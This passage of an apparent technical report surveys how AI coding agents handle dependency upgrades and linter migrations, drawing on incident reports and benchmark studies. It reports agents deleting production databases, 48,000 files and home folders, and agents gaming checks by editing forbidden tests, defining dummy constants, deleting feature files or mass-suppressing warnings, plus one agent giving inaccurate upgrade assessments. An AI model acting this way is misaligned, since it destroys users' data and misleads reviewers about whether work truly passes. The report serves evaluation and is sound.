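A person watching the session could easily have approved the command, since a "diff" normally only compares things. A network allowlist would not have blocked it, because the developer had deliberately given the agent access to that database. A read-only database account would have let the agent examine the production data, but Prisma's attempt to empty the tables would have failed with an error. With a separate test database, the agent could also have tried out changes.

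A Railway customer describes a similar mix-up in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on the company's forum. The customer asked an agent to set up LiteLLM beside a live application. The agent created a new database for LiteLLM but entered the production database's address in the settings, and LiteLLM overwrote the existing data. The customer's cheap plan didn't include backups.

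One wrong address caused both mistakes. Addresses for test and production databases often look alike, so an agent with credentials for both can connect to the wrong database by confusing them once.

### 48,000 files and a Windows shortcut

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The original Reddit post is gone. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the deletion as an allegation, and later articles largely repeat the same story, so they add little to its credibility. The mechanism, however, is a familiar kind of programming error.

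SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. Part of the work was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent wrote its own cleanup program. The program should have removed the junctions and left the real folders alone, but it treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. The program also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history. Readers on Reddit criticized the developer for having no copy on another machine.

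Claude Code has no built-in sandbox on native Windows, so it had no operating-system boundary of its own to protect the live files. An ordinary write limit would have blocked the deletion only if those files were outside the agent's working folder. A container or virtual machine holding only a separate copy of the project would have protected them wherever they were, because the junctions could not have led to them.

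Limits on where an agent can write are most clearly useful against mistakes outside the project. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent deleted a user's home folder after mistaking it for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes the same kind of loss during a test meant to make deletion safer. Claude Code's default sandbox blocks writes to the home folder unless the developer starts the agent there.

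These reports can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen, because they come mostly from people who lost something, and people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. They show that an agent can do all the damage within seconds or minutes, which leaves a person little time to intervene.

### Backups and undo

In several of these cases, backups made the difference between an inconvenience and a disaster, but a backup helps only if the same mistake can't destroy it. PocketOS had backups on the volume that the agent deleted, and the developer with the stock-options software had the project's full Git history on the same machine as the files, so in both cases one action reached the original and the copy.

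A delay before deletion becomes final is another protection. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the decision. Abdelwahab explains that requests sent directly by programs skipped this delay because automated scripts relied on commands taking effect at once. The agent sent its request this way, so its deletion took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

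Such a delay covers only the kind of deletion it was built for. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A reply explained that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards protect against the deletion of a whole volume, while this customer's volume was intact and the database on it had carried out a valid command to erase its contents. Recovering the data would require a backup of the data itself, made before the command ran.

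Anthropic lets Cowork users share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. This would suit an agent that edits documents better than one that upgrades packages, since npm routinely deletes old files from `node_modules` when replacing them with new ones.

For most dependency upgrades, a disposable copy is simpler. The team keeps its repository on a server such as GitHub, and the agent works on a fresh copy in a container, with a credential that can push one new branch but can't alter the others. If the agent ruins the copy, the team deletes it and makes another, losing only that session's work, provided the container held no production password.

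## How often do agents complete a dependency upgrade, and why do they fail?

Agents often fail at dependency upgrades that require changes to source code, though a failed attempt wastes little more than time if the agent works in a disposable copy of the project. In the most careful test so far, by Luo and colleagues, the best of ten configurations completed 100 of 203 upgrades. Other studies of similar work report success rates from about 20% to 99%. Much of this variation comes from which upgrades the researchers chose and whether the agent could see or change the tests used to grade it.

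### How 4,660 pull requests became 203 tasks

Luo and colleagues started with 4,660 pull requests from more than 400 GitHub projects to build their set of tasks, DEPBENCH. A bot such as Dependabot or Renovate opened each pull request, a person then changed the source code or tests, and the maintainers merged the result. The human changes suggest that updating the version number alone was not enough.

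But a pull request can contain many kinds of changes. In an earlier benchmark, BeyondSWE, Luo and colleagues found a "dependency migration" task in which the developers had actually reorganized how a program marks multiple-choice answers and fixed a scoring bug. An agent's failure on this task therefore doesn't show that it can't upgrade a dependency.

They therefore split every pull request into three patches, or sets of edits that can be applied separately. The manifest patch contains the new version numbers, the repair patch the developer's changes to the source code, and the test patch the changes to the tests and their sample data. In js-wacz, for instance, the repair patch replaces `glob.sync` with `globSync`. They then built each project in a container with four combinations of these patches and kept the project only if all four gave the right result.

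| What they built | Required result | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The old project, unchanged | Pass | Projects that were already broken or won't build in the container |
| New version and new tests, no repair | Fail | Upgrades that break nothing the tests can detect |
| New version, new tests and the repair | Pass | Repairs that don't work, and tests that fail for some unrelated reason |
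| New tests and the repair, old version | Fail | Bug fixes and reorganizations that merely shared a pull request with an upgrade |

The fourth condition, that the repair must fail with the old version of the package, excludes tasks built on a developer's bug fix, which would work with either version. The js-wacz repair meets this condition because it imports `globSync`, a function that glob 8 doesn't have.

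Only 203 candidates (4.4%) remained: 68 JavaScript projects, 65 Java, 40 Go, 20 Rust and 10 Python. By design, the set excludes upgrades that a bot can finish alone and those that developers tried and abandoned, which may be the hardest.

The four checks establish that the developer's repair works, but they can't rule out other working repairs. If the new tests enforce an optional choice the developer made, an agent that chose differently will fail them even though its code works.

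### How the agents did

Each agent received the project as it was before the upgrade, with an instruction to make the upgrade and an hour to do it. It could install packages, run the existing tests and read documentation. The researchers blocked the project's own GitHub pages, where the answer was available, and pruned the project's Git history. When the agent finished, the evaluation program added the developer's test patch, which the agent had never seen, and ran those tests.

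Ten configurations each attempted all 203 tasks once, for a total of 2,030 runs. The table shows how many tasks each configuration completed.

| Harness | With GPT-5.5 | With Claude Opus 4.8 | With Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 100 (49.3%) | 88 (43.3%) | 57 (28.1%) |
| Codex | 99 (48.8%) | not tested | not tested |
| OpenCode | 81 (39.9%) | 79 (38.9%) | 53 (26.1%) |
| Claude Code | 70 (34.5%) | 84 (41.4%) | 57 (28.1%) |

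The 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 42.5% to 56.1%, so Copilot CLI's one-task lead over Codex is too small to be meaningful. The gap between Copilot CLI and Claude Code, both running GPT-5.5, is more meaningful at 30 tasks, or 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI but loses to it in Claude Code, so which model is best at upgrades depends on the harness.

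Of the 203 tasks, 138 (68%) were completed by at least one of the ten configurations, and 65 were completed by none. The best single configuration completed 49.3%.

Results also differed by language. The best configuration for Java completed 40 of 65 tasks, while no configuration completed half of the JavaScript tasks. With GPT-5.5, all four harnesses failed on the same half of the JavaScript tasks and all four completed another quarter, whereas on 37 of the 65 Java tasks some harnesses succeeded and others failed. Luo and colleagues found no single cause for these differences. The Python figures cover only ten tasks, so they are of little use for comparison.

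The completion rate varied with what the held-out tests check. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 completed 34 of the 47 tasks (72%) in which the developer had changed only sample data or test setup. It completed 66 of the other 156 (42%), in which the tests check behavior more directly. The 42% rate is the better guide to upgrades in which a library's behavior matters to the project.

These results come from models that are no longer the newest. Luo and colleagues used two later models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to help analyze the failures, but they don't report either one attempting the tasks. Newer models may well do better, but how much better is unknown.

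### Where the repairs went wrong

Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined the record of each of the 1,262 failed runs alongside the developer's fix and assigned whichever of eight labels applied. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, settled their disagreements.

The most common label, on 36.5% of the failed runs, was incomplete migration, meaning that the agent updated some of the affected code but missed the rest. The second most common was wrong behavior (31.5%), where the repaired program ran but gave results that were wrong for the new version. In 28.6%, the agent misdiagnosed the problem, for instance by blaming the network settings when the library had removed a function. The remaining labels covered failed installations, timeouts, crashes, runs that never attempted the upgrade, and tampering with tests.

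The percentages don't add up to 100 because a run could receive several labels, and the 1,262 runs received 1,919 in total. The percentages are also uncertain because the first two models often disagreed on the labels. Before the third model was used, their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to believe that all three leading problems are common, but I would not rely on their exact order.

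The labels help explain the gap between harnesses. With GPT-5.5, incomplete migration occurs in 37 to 43 runs in each of the four harnesses, but failed installations and builds range from 9 runs in Copilot CLI to 38 in Claude Code. OpenCode ran out of time in 36 runs and never attempted the upgrade in 24, compared with 10 and 1 for Copilot CLI. The weaker harnesses seem to have fallen behind mostly because they failed to start the upgrade, install and build it, or finish in time, and less because they misunderstood it.

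Agents tampered with tests in 71 failed runs (5.6%). The evaluation program put the held-out tests in place before grading, so an agent gained little by weakening a test. The figure also excludes successful runs, because nobody labeled them. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents would tamper with tests if that were a way to pass.

#### A number of the wrong type

Luo and colleagues describe two failures in detail. The first involves renoglaab, a program written in Go that uses a library to communicate with GitLab, a code-hosting service. The task was to upgrade the library from version 0.161.1 to 1.2.0. The new version changed the numbers that identify merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) from type `int` to `int64`. Both types hold whole numbers, but Go requires an explicit conversion between them.

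The developer changed the type everywhere, including in a helper function that returns a list of these numbers:

```
- func listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int
+ func listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int64
```

Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the code that interacts with the library but left the helper function still converting the numbers back to `int`. The program compiled, but the held-out test failed because it compared the helper's output with a list of `int64` values.

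Luo and colleagues' description of this as a typical incomplete migration is debatable. The library's migration guide, which they quote, gives developers the choice of adopting `int64` or converting the values to `int`, and the agents converted them. In Go, the two types hold the same range of numbers on a 64-bit computer, so the conversion loses nothing. On a 32-bit machine, a very large identifier could come out wrong. A reviewer might reasonably prefer the developer's version, but many would have merged the agents' version.

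A similar doubt applies to a task that upgrades the package manager pnpm in create-typescript-app, a program that generates new projects. The held-out test requires the generated projects to use pnpm 9 as well, which is sensible but is as much a product decision as a repair. Each choice like this makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are, and nobody has counted how many of the 203 tasks contain one.

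#### An error that should have stayed

The second failure, which is harder to excuse, came from a task to upgrade Apache TinkerPop from 3.7.4 to 3.8.0 in ArcadeDB, a database that supports TinkerPop's query language, Gremlin. An existing ArcadeDB test added one to the largest value Java's `long` type can hold and checked for a numerical answer. From version 3.8.0, TinkerPop stops with an overflow error instead, and its upgrade guide lists this as a breaking change.

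The same two configurations added or altered a local version of TinkerPop's number-handling code so the old behavior continued. Both repairs failed because the held-out test checks for the overflow error. The developer instead made a small change to the code that compares values and let the new error through.

The agents' mistake makes sense if they were trying to make the existing tests pass. The old test fails after the upgrade, and restoring the old arithmetic is one way to make it pass. The correct repair requires rewriting the test, so a strict rule against editing tests would push an agent toward the wrong answer. Without such a rule, though, an agent could just delete the test. To choose correctly, it has to find out that TinkerPop's developers changed the behavior on purpose.

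### Why other studies get such different numbers

*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita et al., 2026) reports a 99% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than those in DEPBENCH. Agents had to repair Python projects whose tests had begun to fail as new versions of their dependencies came out. One of the researchers had first examined 196 projects and kept the 100 that he could repair himself within two hours by editing Python files. The median repair was two lines long. He had also corrected the tests in advance where the new versions required it, and the agent could run those tests up to ten times.

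These conditions are close to ideal, since the agent had a small problem and could check its answer against the same tests that would grade it. But it could also pass those tests without solving the problem. In one project, a networking library had moved some constants (named fixed values) to another file. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for them in several places, gave up and defined dummy constants instead. The import errors went away and the tests passed, but any untested code that used the constants would get made-up values.

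*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an 87.4% success rate for Codex with GPT-5.5, compared with the 48.8% that Luo and colleagues found for the same configuration in DEPBENCH. The benchmark in *DepRepair* is also named DepBench, but its 95 tasks are drawn from ten popular libraries, each going through a well-documented change such as JUnit 4 to 5 or Vue 2 to 3. Thousands of developers have made these migrations and written about them, so a model has probably seen many examples. Every method in the paper's breakdown by type passed all the tasks that required only new import paths, but Codex passed 65% of those where the library's whole design had changed, as in many of the Vue tasks.

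The reported figures are inconsistent, however. Codex made no changes on 21 of the 95 tasks, so it could have repaired at most 74, yet it has 83 reported passes. Claude Code has the same problem, with 35 empty results and 77 passes. Either some tasks pass without any repair or the two sets of counts come from different runs. Codex's 87.4% pass rate is probably too unreliable to support a strong conclusion, although well-known migrations are surely easier than obscure ones.

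#### Who controls the tests

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a success rate can depend on edits to the tests. The study used 193 Python projects whose tests passed in their original environment but failed with Python 3.13 and current dependencies. Agents had to get the tests passing again without editing them. Five configurations appeared to succeed on 36.8% to 51.8% of the projects.

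The researchers then undid all the agents' edits to test files and reran the tests. The success rates of the four Claude Code configurations, each using a different model, fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%. The rate for GPT-5.2 in Codex fell only from 51.8% to 49.7%. The instructions had forbidden edits to tests in every case.

About 90% of these test edits were plausible updates, such as moving a test from an abandoned testing tool to a current one, and the other 10% skipped or weakened tests. But the edits replaced repairs that the agent could have made. Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code passed 41.5% of the projects when Lin and colleagues blocked changes to tests during the run, compared with 22.8% when they undid its test edits afterward. In the cerberus project, both the source code and a test imported a module that no longer existed. With test edits blocked, Kimi wrote a small substitute for the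 module, and the original test worked again.

Even an unmodified test suite can miss many problems. Lin and colleagues took 34 unmaintained projects whose tests passed after an agent's repair and tried to use the software in realistic ways. It worked in 22 cases. Only 12 remained after they searched further for bugs and excluded patches that hadn't addressed the original problem.

In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) asked an agent to remove the dependencies of Flask, a Python framework for building websites, rather than upgrade them. The agent, GPT-5.4 in a harness named pi, completed all 64 removals in two sessions, with the project building and its tests passing.

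The agent could edit the tests, though, and it added or changed tests in 57 of the 64 removals. At least one edit changed what the original test had required Flask to do. In another case, a broad test run failed, but the agent judged the failure unrelated to its work and finished with a narrower set of tests. The completion rate also overstates what some removals achieved. Leaving aside 12 packages that disappeared as a side effect of other removals, the agent dropped the feature or development tool that needed the package in 17 cases and copied the package's source code into Flask in 13. Kitada and colleagues acknowledge that completion is a weak criterion. The study shows how easily an agent can reach 100% completion when it can edit the tests, but it covers one project, with one run of each session, and tells us little about upgrades.

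#### A precision of 71.4%

*LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at J.P. Morgan, describes a system of cooperating agents. One summarizes the code, another uses the summaries and a migration guide to decide what to change, and a third, running GPT-4o, makes the changes. The system then builds the project, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Its reported precision was 71.4% on three artificial Java projects, an older figure that also needs careful interpretation.

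Precision is the share of the system's edits that were correct, and this figure comes from a single upgrade. A human developer had removed 37 lines and added 50. The system removed seven lines, five of which the developer had also removed, and added four, two of which matched the developer's. An agent can achieve high precision by making few edits, as this one did. The upgrade cost $0.45, compared with $2.38 for a general-purpose coding agent that removed 128 lines, only 22 of them correctly.

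### Finding out what changed

Dependency upgrades would be easier for a model that already knew every version of every library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) tests that knowledge with 328 short Python problems, each of which requires code that works with a particular version of a library. Most of the large models solved between 48% and 51% of the problems on the first attempt. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 55.2%.

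Most of these models are now old, but the library versions in the problems are older, dating from 2014 to 2023, so the models had probably seen them in training. They had trouble telling the versions apart. In one problem, the code must work with Flask 3.0.0, which had removed an older way of converting data to JSON, a common text format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the old way, so its code fails immediately, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used the replacement.

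Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 48.8% to 65.9% when it could see the result of one test and try again. Access to the library's documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%. These gains are a good reason to let an agent install the package and run the code rather than rely on its memory.

Weak knowledge of versions may also affect which version an agent picks when nobody specifies one. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 117,062 dependency changes in real pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The gap is small, and agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

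#### When the error message points elsewhere

Feedback is less useful when a library changes its behavior but keeps its interface. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such upgrades in *Who Broke Me?*, each of which made at least one test fail. They ran mini-SWE-agent on these upgrades with two inexpensive models. The average pass rate was 49.7% with qwen3-coder and 60.0% with GLM-4.5-Air.

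One of the projects is a chatbot plugin that helps people choose a coffee shop. It called `_.sample()`, from the JavaScript library lodash, to pick three shops at random. In the new version of lodash, `_.sample()` returns only one shop, and picking several requires a separate function, `_.sampleSize()`. JavaScript raises no error for the extra argument, so the old call still runs. Six tests fail, and none of their messages mentions lodash. The agent kept rewriting `pickWinner`, the function that the failing tests pointed to, until it ran out of steps.

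In about two-thirds of the failed runs, the agent never identified the library function responsible. In 61% of the runs with qwen3-coder and 83% of those with GLM-4.5-Air, it read neither the upgraded library's code nor its documentation. The stronger models in DEPBENCH looked at the library's code much more often.

Reading all the changes isn't practical either, because the median difference between the old and new versions of a library in this collection was 115,866 lines. Chen and colleagues wrote a program, BBCFixer, that runs the failing test once with each version and records every call to the library. It picks out a call that returned different results, giving priority to calls from the project's own code, and uses the function's name to find the relevant parts of the library's changes. With this information, the agent identified `_.sample()` within five steps and made the one-line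 repair within 26. Average success rates rose to 58.0% and 67.3%, a useful gain, but about a third or more of the runs still failed.

Documentation seems to need the same kind of filtering. Yang and colleagues found that including a library's raw changelog and migration guide in the request lowered the success rate of Codex by 13.7 percentage points and that of Claude Code by 23.2. A short list of old names and their replacements, combined with directions to the affected code and advice on how to edit it, raised the success rate of a model working without a harness. These findings are suggestive at best, given the problems with their counts, but they fit one result from DEPBENCH. Codex consulted documentation far more often than Copilot CLI there, yet the number of tasks they completed differed by only one.

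Luo and colleagues turned their own findings into a page of instructions called DepUpgrader. It tells the agent to:

- confirm the new version in the manifest and lockfile
- write down each old function, its replacement and the evidence for it, without guessing
- search the whole project for affected code, including wrappers and aliases
- edit all of it consistently and leave compatible code alone
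- run the checks after the last edit and search again for old usages

With these instructions, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 went from 100 completed tasks to 115, and Codex went from 99 to 105. These are relative gains of 15.0% and 6.1%, or 7.4 and 3.0 percentage points. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same 203 tasks, so the gain on other projects could be smaller.

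The Codex gain could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran all their tasks three times, and an unaided agent's best round was 2 to 4 points above its average, even though nothing changed between rounds. Results on individual tasks varied far more. With qwen3-coder, the unaided agent passed 33 of the 100 tasks in all three rounds and 68 in at least one. A successful repair cost about ten cents, so a team could afford to run the agent several times on every upgrade, but it would need a test it trusted to choose which attempt to keep.

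## How do agents handle linter and type-checker migrations?

Agents are good at clearing the problems that a linter or type checker reports, but they often do it in ways the team wouldn't want. The tool reports how many problems remain, so an agent can keep working until there are none, without the good test suite needed to judge a dependency upgrade. But the agent can also reach zero by silencing warnings, turning off rules or deleting the code that caused them.

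Researchers have run a few controlled studies of agents clearing warnings from a single tool. Evidence about moving a whole project from one tool to another comes mostly from practitioners' accounts of their own work.

### From ESLint to Biome

Teams usually change linters for speed or to replace several tools with one. Some JavaScript teams have moved from ESLint to Biome, which also formats code, and some Python teams from flake8 to Ruff. Somebody has to translate the old configuration, decide what to do about rules that the new linter lacks, deal with new findings and update CI.

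Biome's command `biome migrate eslint --write` translates much of an ESLint configuration into a Biome one. For example, ESLint's `eqeqeq`, a rule against the loose comparison `==`, becomes `noDoubleEquals`. Biome's *Migrate from other tools* explains that the command turns on only the rules it has migrated, and that by default it migrates only those with an identical equivalent. Other Biome rules, such as `noThisInStatic`, are listed in Biome's *Rules sources* as only "inspired" by a rule in another linter. A developer can include the inspired rules too, but some lack options that the originals have, and some behave differently on purpose.

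Other rules don't carry over at all. Copes's *Biome* says these include a team's custom rules and some ESLint plugin features, and advises comparing the enabled rules before uninstalling ESLint. According to Biome's release notes, its migration command now gives a reason for each rule it doesn't migrate, so an agent can at least give the team a list. For each rule, the team could then write a replacement, keep ESLint running for that rule alone or decide to live without it. Ruff makes translation easier by keeping most of flake8's rule codes, so `F401` still means an unused import. It has its own versions of popular flake8 plugins but can't load the originals, so a team's private plugin has no equivalent until somebody rewrites it.

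New findings can appear even if every rule has an exact match. Biome doesn't recognize ESLint's suppression comments, which exempt particular lines from checking, so it reports problems that the team had already approved as exceptions. The migrated configuration also leaves Biome's Git integration off, which makes Biome check files that Git is set to ignore. A build program generates many of these files, so the next build will overwrite any fixes an agent makes to them.

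Finally, CI has to run the new linter. An agent might change the command developers type but overlook a separate CI file that still calls ESLint. If the migrated rules only produce warnings, CI may pass no matter how many violations there are.

### Six missing rules

Suppose a project enforces 60 ESLint rules, its code obeys all of them, and Biome has equivalents for only 54. An agent runs the migration command, removes ESLint and runs Biome, which reports no violations, the same result ESLint gave before the migration. The matching results don't show that the migration kept every rule, because the code has no violations to find and Biome would report none even if it enforced no rules. If a developer later breaks one of the six missing rules, Biome won't report it.

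The agent can find rules lost in the migration by testing deliberate violations. On a temporary branch, it writes 60 short files, each breaking one rule, and runs both the old and new linters on them.

| Code checked | Rules that report a violation in ESLint | Rules that report a violation in Biome |
|---|---|---|
| The real project | 0 | 0 |
| The 60 planted files | 60 | 54 |

The agent should compare the results rule by rule, since a file that breaks two rules can hide a gap in the total. Writing 60 files that each break a rule is tedious for a person but quick for an agent. The agent can check each file by running ESLint on it, since a file that doesn't trigger its rule there is useless as a test.

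Testing only a few rules is unreliable. Testing five rules picked at random would find none of the six gaps 58% of the time, and testing ten would find none 32% of the time.

Even the full set can miss a change in a rule's options. If the limit on a function's length rose from 50 lines to 100, a planted function of 500 lines would break both limits and miss the change, so the agent needs one of 51 lines, which breaks only the old limit. The agent should also plant violations in any folder with its own settings, such as the tests.

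### When silencing a warning is reasonable

Biome's documentation shows that one comment can silence a rule for the next line or, at the top of a file, for the whole file. These comments can help teams adopt rules gradually. In a feature request copied on Polar, a developer moving a large codebase to Biome wanted to turn on rules that had hundreds or thousands of violations, too many to fix in one pull request. The developer proposed that Biome write the suppression comments automatically, so that the rules would apply to new code immediately and people could remove the comments in later pull requests.

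This plan is sensible as long as the team knows how many suppressions the code contains. If an agent takes a project from 300 findings to none by adding 280 suppressions, the old code has hardly improved.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system of agents that does the same kind of work for type checking. The agents added TypeScript's checks to 81,000 lines of old JavaScript in two company repositories, and dealt with all 633 initial errors in 20 minutes for about $25. An experienced developer had previously needed a full working day. However, the agents added about 409 suppressions, so they probably silenced more errors than they fixed. Pohle judged 383 of these necessary because fixing the errors would have changed what the program did. The agents marked real bugs for a person to review and left a neutral explanation on the rest.

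TypeScript removes type annotations when it turns a file into ordinary JavaScript, so adding them should leave that JavaScript unchanged. After every edit, the system compared the JavaScript from before and after and alerted the agent to any difference. This is a stricter check on behavior than counting errors, and it works without a test suite. However, it only works for edits that should have no effect on the running program, and many linter fixes have to change the code itself.

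### What happens when the checker is the only judge

Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, tested how agents handle errors that annotations can't fix. The errors came from NullAway, a checker that finds places where a Java program might crash because a value is missing, or "null". Twelve projects had 1,119 of these errors in total. The researchers compared mini-SWE-agent, the harness with only a shell, with their own tool, NullRepair, which leads the model through a flowchart and shows it how the project handles the same value elsewhere. Both used GPT-5.1.

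The agent could run the build and NullAway to check its work, and it cleared 78% of the errors, compared with 63% for NullRepair. The researchers then ran the projects' tests, about 15,000 of them. After the agent's changes 1,233 failed, compared with 35 after NullRepair's. The agent broke tests in eight of the twelve projects, and NullRepair did so in two. The failure counts may exaggerate the difference in how many mistakes each made, because a single bad edit can break hundreds of tests and one project accounts for half of the agent's failures.

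In one project, a function looked up a communication channel and returned null if there wasn't one. The agent made the function stop with an error instead, which cleared the NullAway error. But another part of the program created a new channel only when the function returned null, so after the repair it could never create one. NullRepair found no fix within its budget and left the code unchanged, which was the better outcome even though it counts against NullRepair in the error totals.

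Running tests on each change catches some of these problems. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) gave an agent 1,000 warnings from SonarQube, a tool that looks for bugs and poor style, in 106 Java projects. The agent decides whether each warning is a false alarm, then suppresses the false alarms and fixes the rest. The system accepts a change only if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new warnings have appeared and the tests pass.

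The agent met these conditions for 96.8% of the warnings, at about three cents each. One of the researchers then examined 291 results by hand and judged 86.3% of them correct. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, so current agents may do better.

Some warnings are false alarms. SonarQube advised deleting a field that seemed unused in its class, but the Lombok library was generating code from it, so deleting it would have broken the program. The agent recognized false alarms less reliably than real problems. Of the 100 warnings in the inspected set that it dismissed as false alarms, 19 were real. The automatic checks do little to catch these mistakes, because a suppression removes the warning whether or not it was real. Across all 1,000 warnings, the agent dismissed 304 as false alarms, and 303 of those suppressions passed the checks. A reviewer with limited time should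 probably read the suppressions first.

#### Deleting the problem

Newer models can also take a more drastic approach. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, such as a database module that imported code from the website. Three Claude models in Claude Code had to review each pull request and fix any problems it introduced. Each model tried each pull request five times.

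Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, removed or emptied a newly added file in 44 of its 125 runs. This removed the violation, but also at least part of the feature that the pull request was meant to add. The model repaired the code in 45% of runs, but its success rate would be 80% if we counted only whether the violation had disappeared.

The models did much better when an external checker reported the location of each violation and flagged any file they deleted. With this checker, Fable produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 93% of runs. When the deletion warnings were turned off, it went back to deleting files in 17 runs. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents had no compiler or tests, so the gain might be smaller in an ordinary project.

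A list of findings can also make an agent less thorough. One planted defect broke four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, fixed only that call. Without the checker, it repaired the whole defect every time.

Wynter also gave the agents five correct pull requests. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs, and Fable edited it in 20 and removed a feature in the other five. The agents may have made these changes because they were instructed to fix problems, which implied that problems existed. For a linter migration, "fix these 40 findings" is therefore a safer request than "clean up the code".

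### Lint fixes at WhatsApp

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at WhatsApp received more than 1,000 automated lint fixes. The system was simpler than a coding agent. A fixed program sent the model a few dozen lines around each problem, inserted the model's answer, and ran the linter, the compiler and some tests, with up to five attempts. A person then reviewed the change.

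Across 11 kinds of lint warning, developers merged between 9% and 100% of the changes that nobody edited by hand, though the 100% covers only 15 changes. Part of the variation came from who reviewed the changes. A dedicated team reviewed two of the kinds, which had merge rates of 83% and 87%. Changes for a third kind went to the owners of the affected code across the company, many of whom ignored the requests, and the merge rate was 31%. Merge rates like these are so dependent on the reviewers that they are a poor measure of how often the model was right.

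When WhatsApp wanted to remove every use of an unsafe library from its server code, the system produced 632 changes. Developers accepted 252 as they were, edited another 312, mostly to fix names or formatting, and abandoned 68, including 16 duplicates. In total, 89% of the changes were usable, but people still had to handle the rare and difficult cases themselves.

### Culture Amp's trials

O'Neil, who works on developer tools at Culture Amp, gave a candid account of three maintenance trials in a talk on September 12, 2025 (Conffab, 2025). The tools have changed a great deal since then. At the time, Claude Code had a context window of 200,000 tokens, and subagents were new enough that he expected competitors to copy them. The exact results are weak evidence about today's agents, but the way he divided up the work is still useful.

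#### Too many branches at once

Culture Amp already used Renovate for dependency updates and combined the safe ones into a single pull request. In one repository, this handled 18 updates but left about the same number that had breaking changes or failed CI. O'Neil asked an agent to check all the remaining branches and say which could be merged. The agent posted incorrect comments, in some cases stating that an update had no breaking changes when the release notes in the same pull request listed them.

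O'Neil thinks the agent mixed up details from different updates because they were all in one context. He then gave the work to subagents with separate contexts, including one that found the relevant error in the build logs and one that assessed the update. This "mostly worked". In one of the new comments, the agents correctly urged caution, identified what was missing from the build's setup and recommended that an engineer investigate. O'Neil didn't measure how many comments were right in either version.

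#### From Flow to TypeScript

Culture Amp once used Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript, in 940 files. By 2025 it had converted all but 22 of them to TypeScript. An employee first tried a long prompt asking an agent to modernize everything about a file at once, including its types, styling and tests. The agent couldn't finish on its own, but it gave the employee a start, and some of the results were good enough to merge after more work.

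O'Neil preferred to make one kind of change across all the files, because repetitive changes are easier to review. His first prompt asked Copilot to convert everything and fix the errors. After four or five files, the agent said it would speed things up with a script and tried crude find-and-replace commands that damaged the code. O'Neil told it to go back to the original task. It eventually converted all 22 files, leaving 152 errors in 19 of them.

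Next he wrote a script to do the predictable parts. It found the files, renamed them and saved each result. To convert the contents, it called a model once per file. This left fewer errors, though he didn't record how many, and the model couldn't test whether its output compiled.

In the third version, the script called Claude Code for each file, so the agent could run the TypeScript compiler and try again. The converted files had one compiler error in total. The conversion took 1,107 turns and cost $6.53, or about 50 turns and 30 cents per file.

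The drop from 152 errors to one is partly due to the instructions. O'Neil had told the agent to suppress any error it couldn't fix in five attempts, and two of the files ended up with suppressions throughout. The compiler feedback very probably helped, but the trial can't show by how much, because he changed the harness and the division of work at the same time and reports only one run of each version. O'Neil still had to deal with some tricky cases himself.

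#### Scripts to throw away

The third trial was an upgrade of Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages, to version 4. A senior engineer had needed three or four weeks to upgrade the first repository, and about 50 others remained. This time O'Neil's team asked Copilot to write a codemod for each kind of change, instead of asking an agent to edit the files. They gave it a short description of each change with an example of the code before and after. One codemod changed how stylesheets import other stylesheets.

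The team ran these codemods across the repositories and reviewed the resulting changes, but not the codemods themselves, which it planned to discard. In one repository the upgrade changed 80 files. A dashboard in the talk shows the work partly done: 11 repositories had succeeded, 16 had stopped at an error or a broken step, and the rest were skipped, in progress or without a result.

### When failures become the work queue

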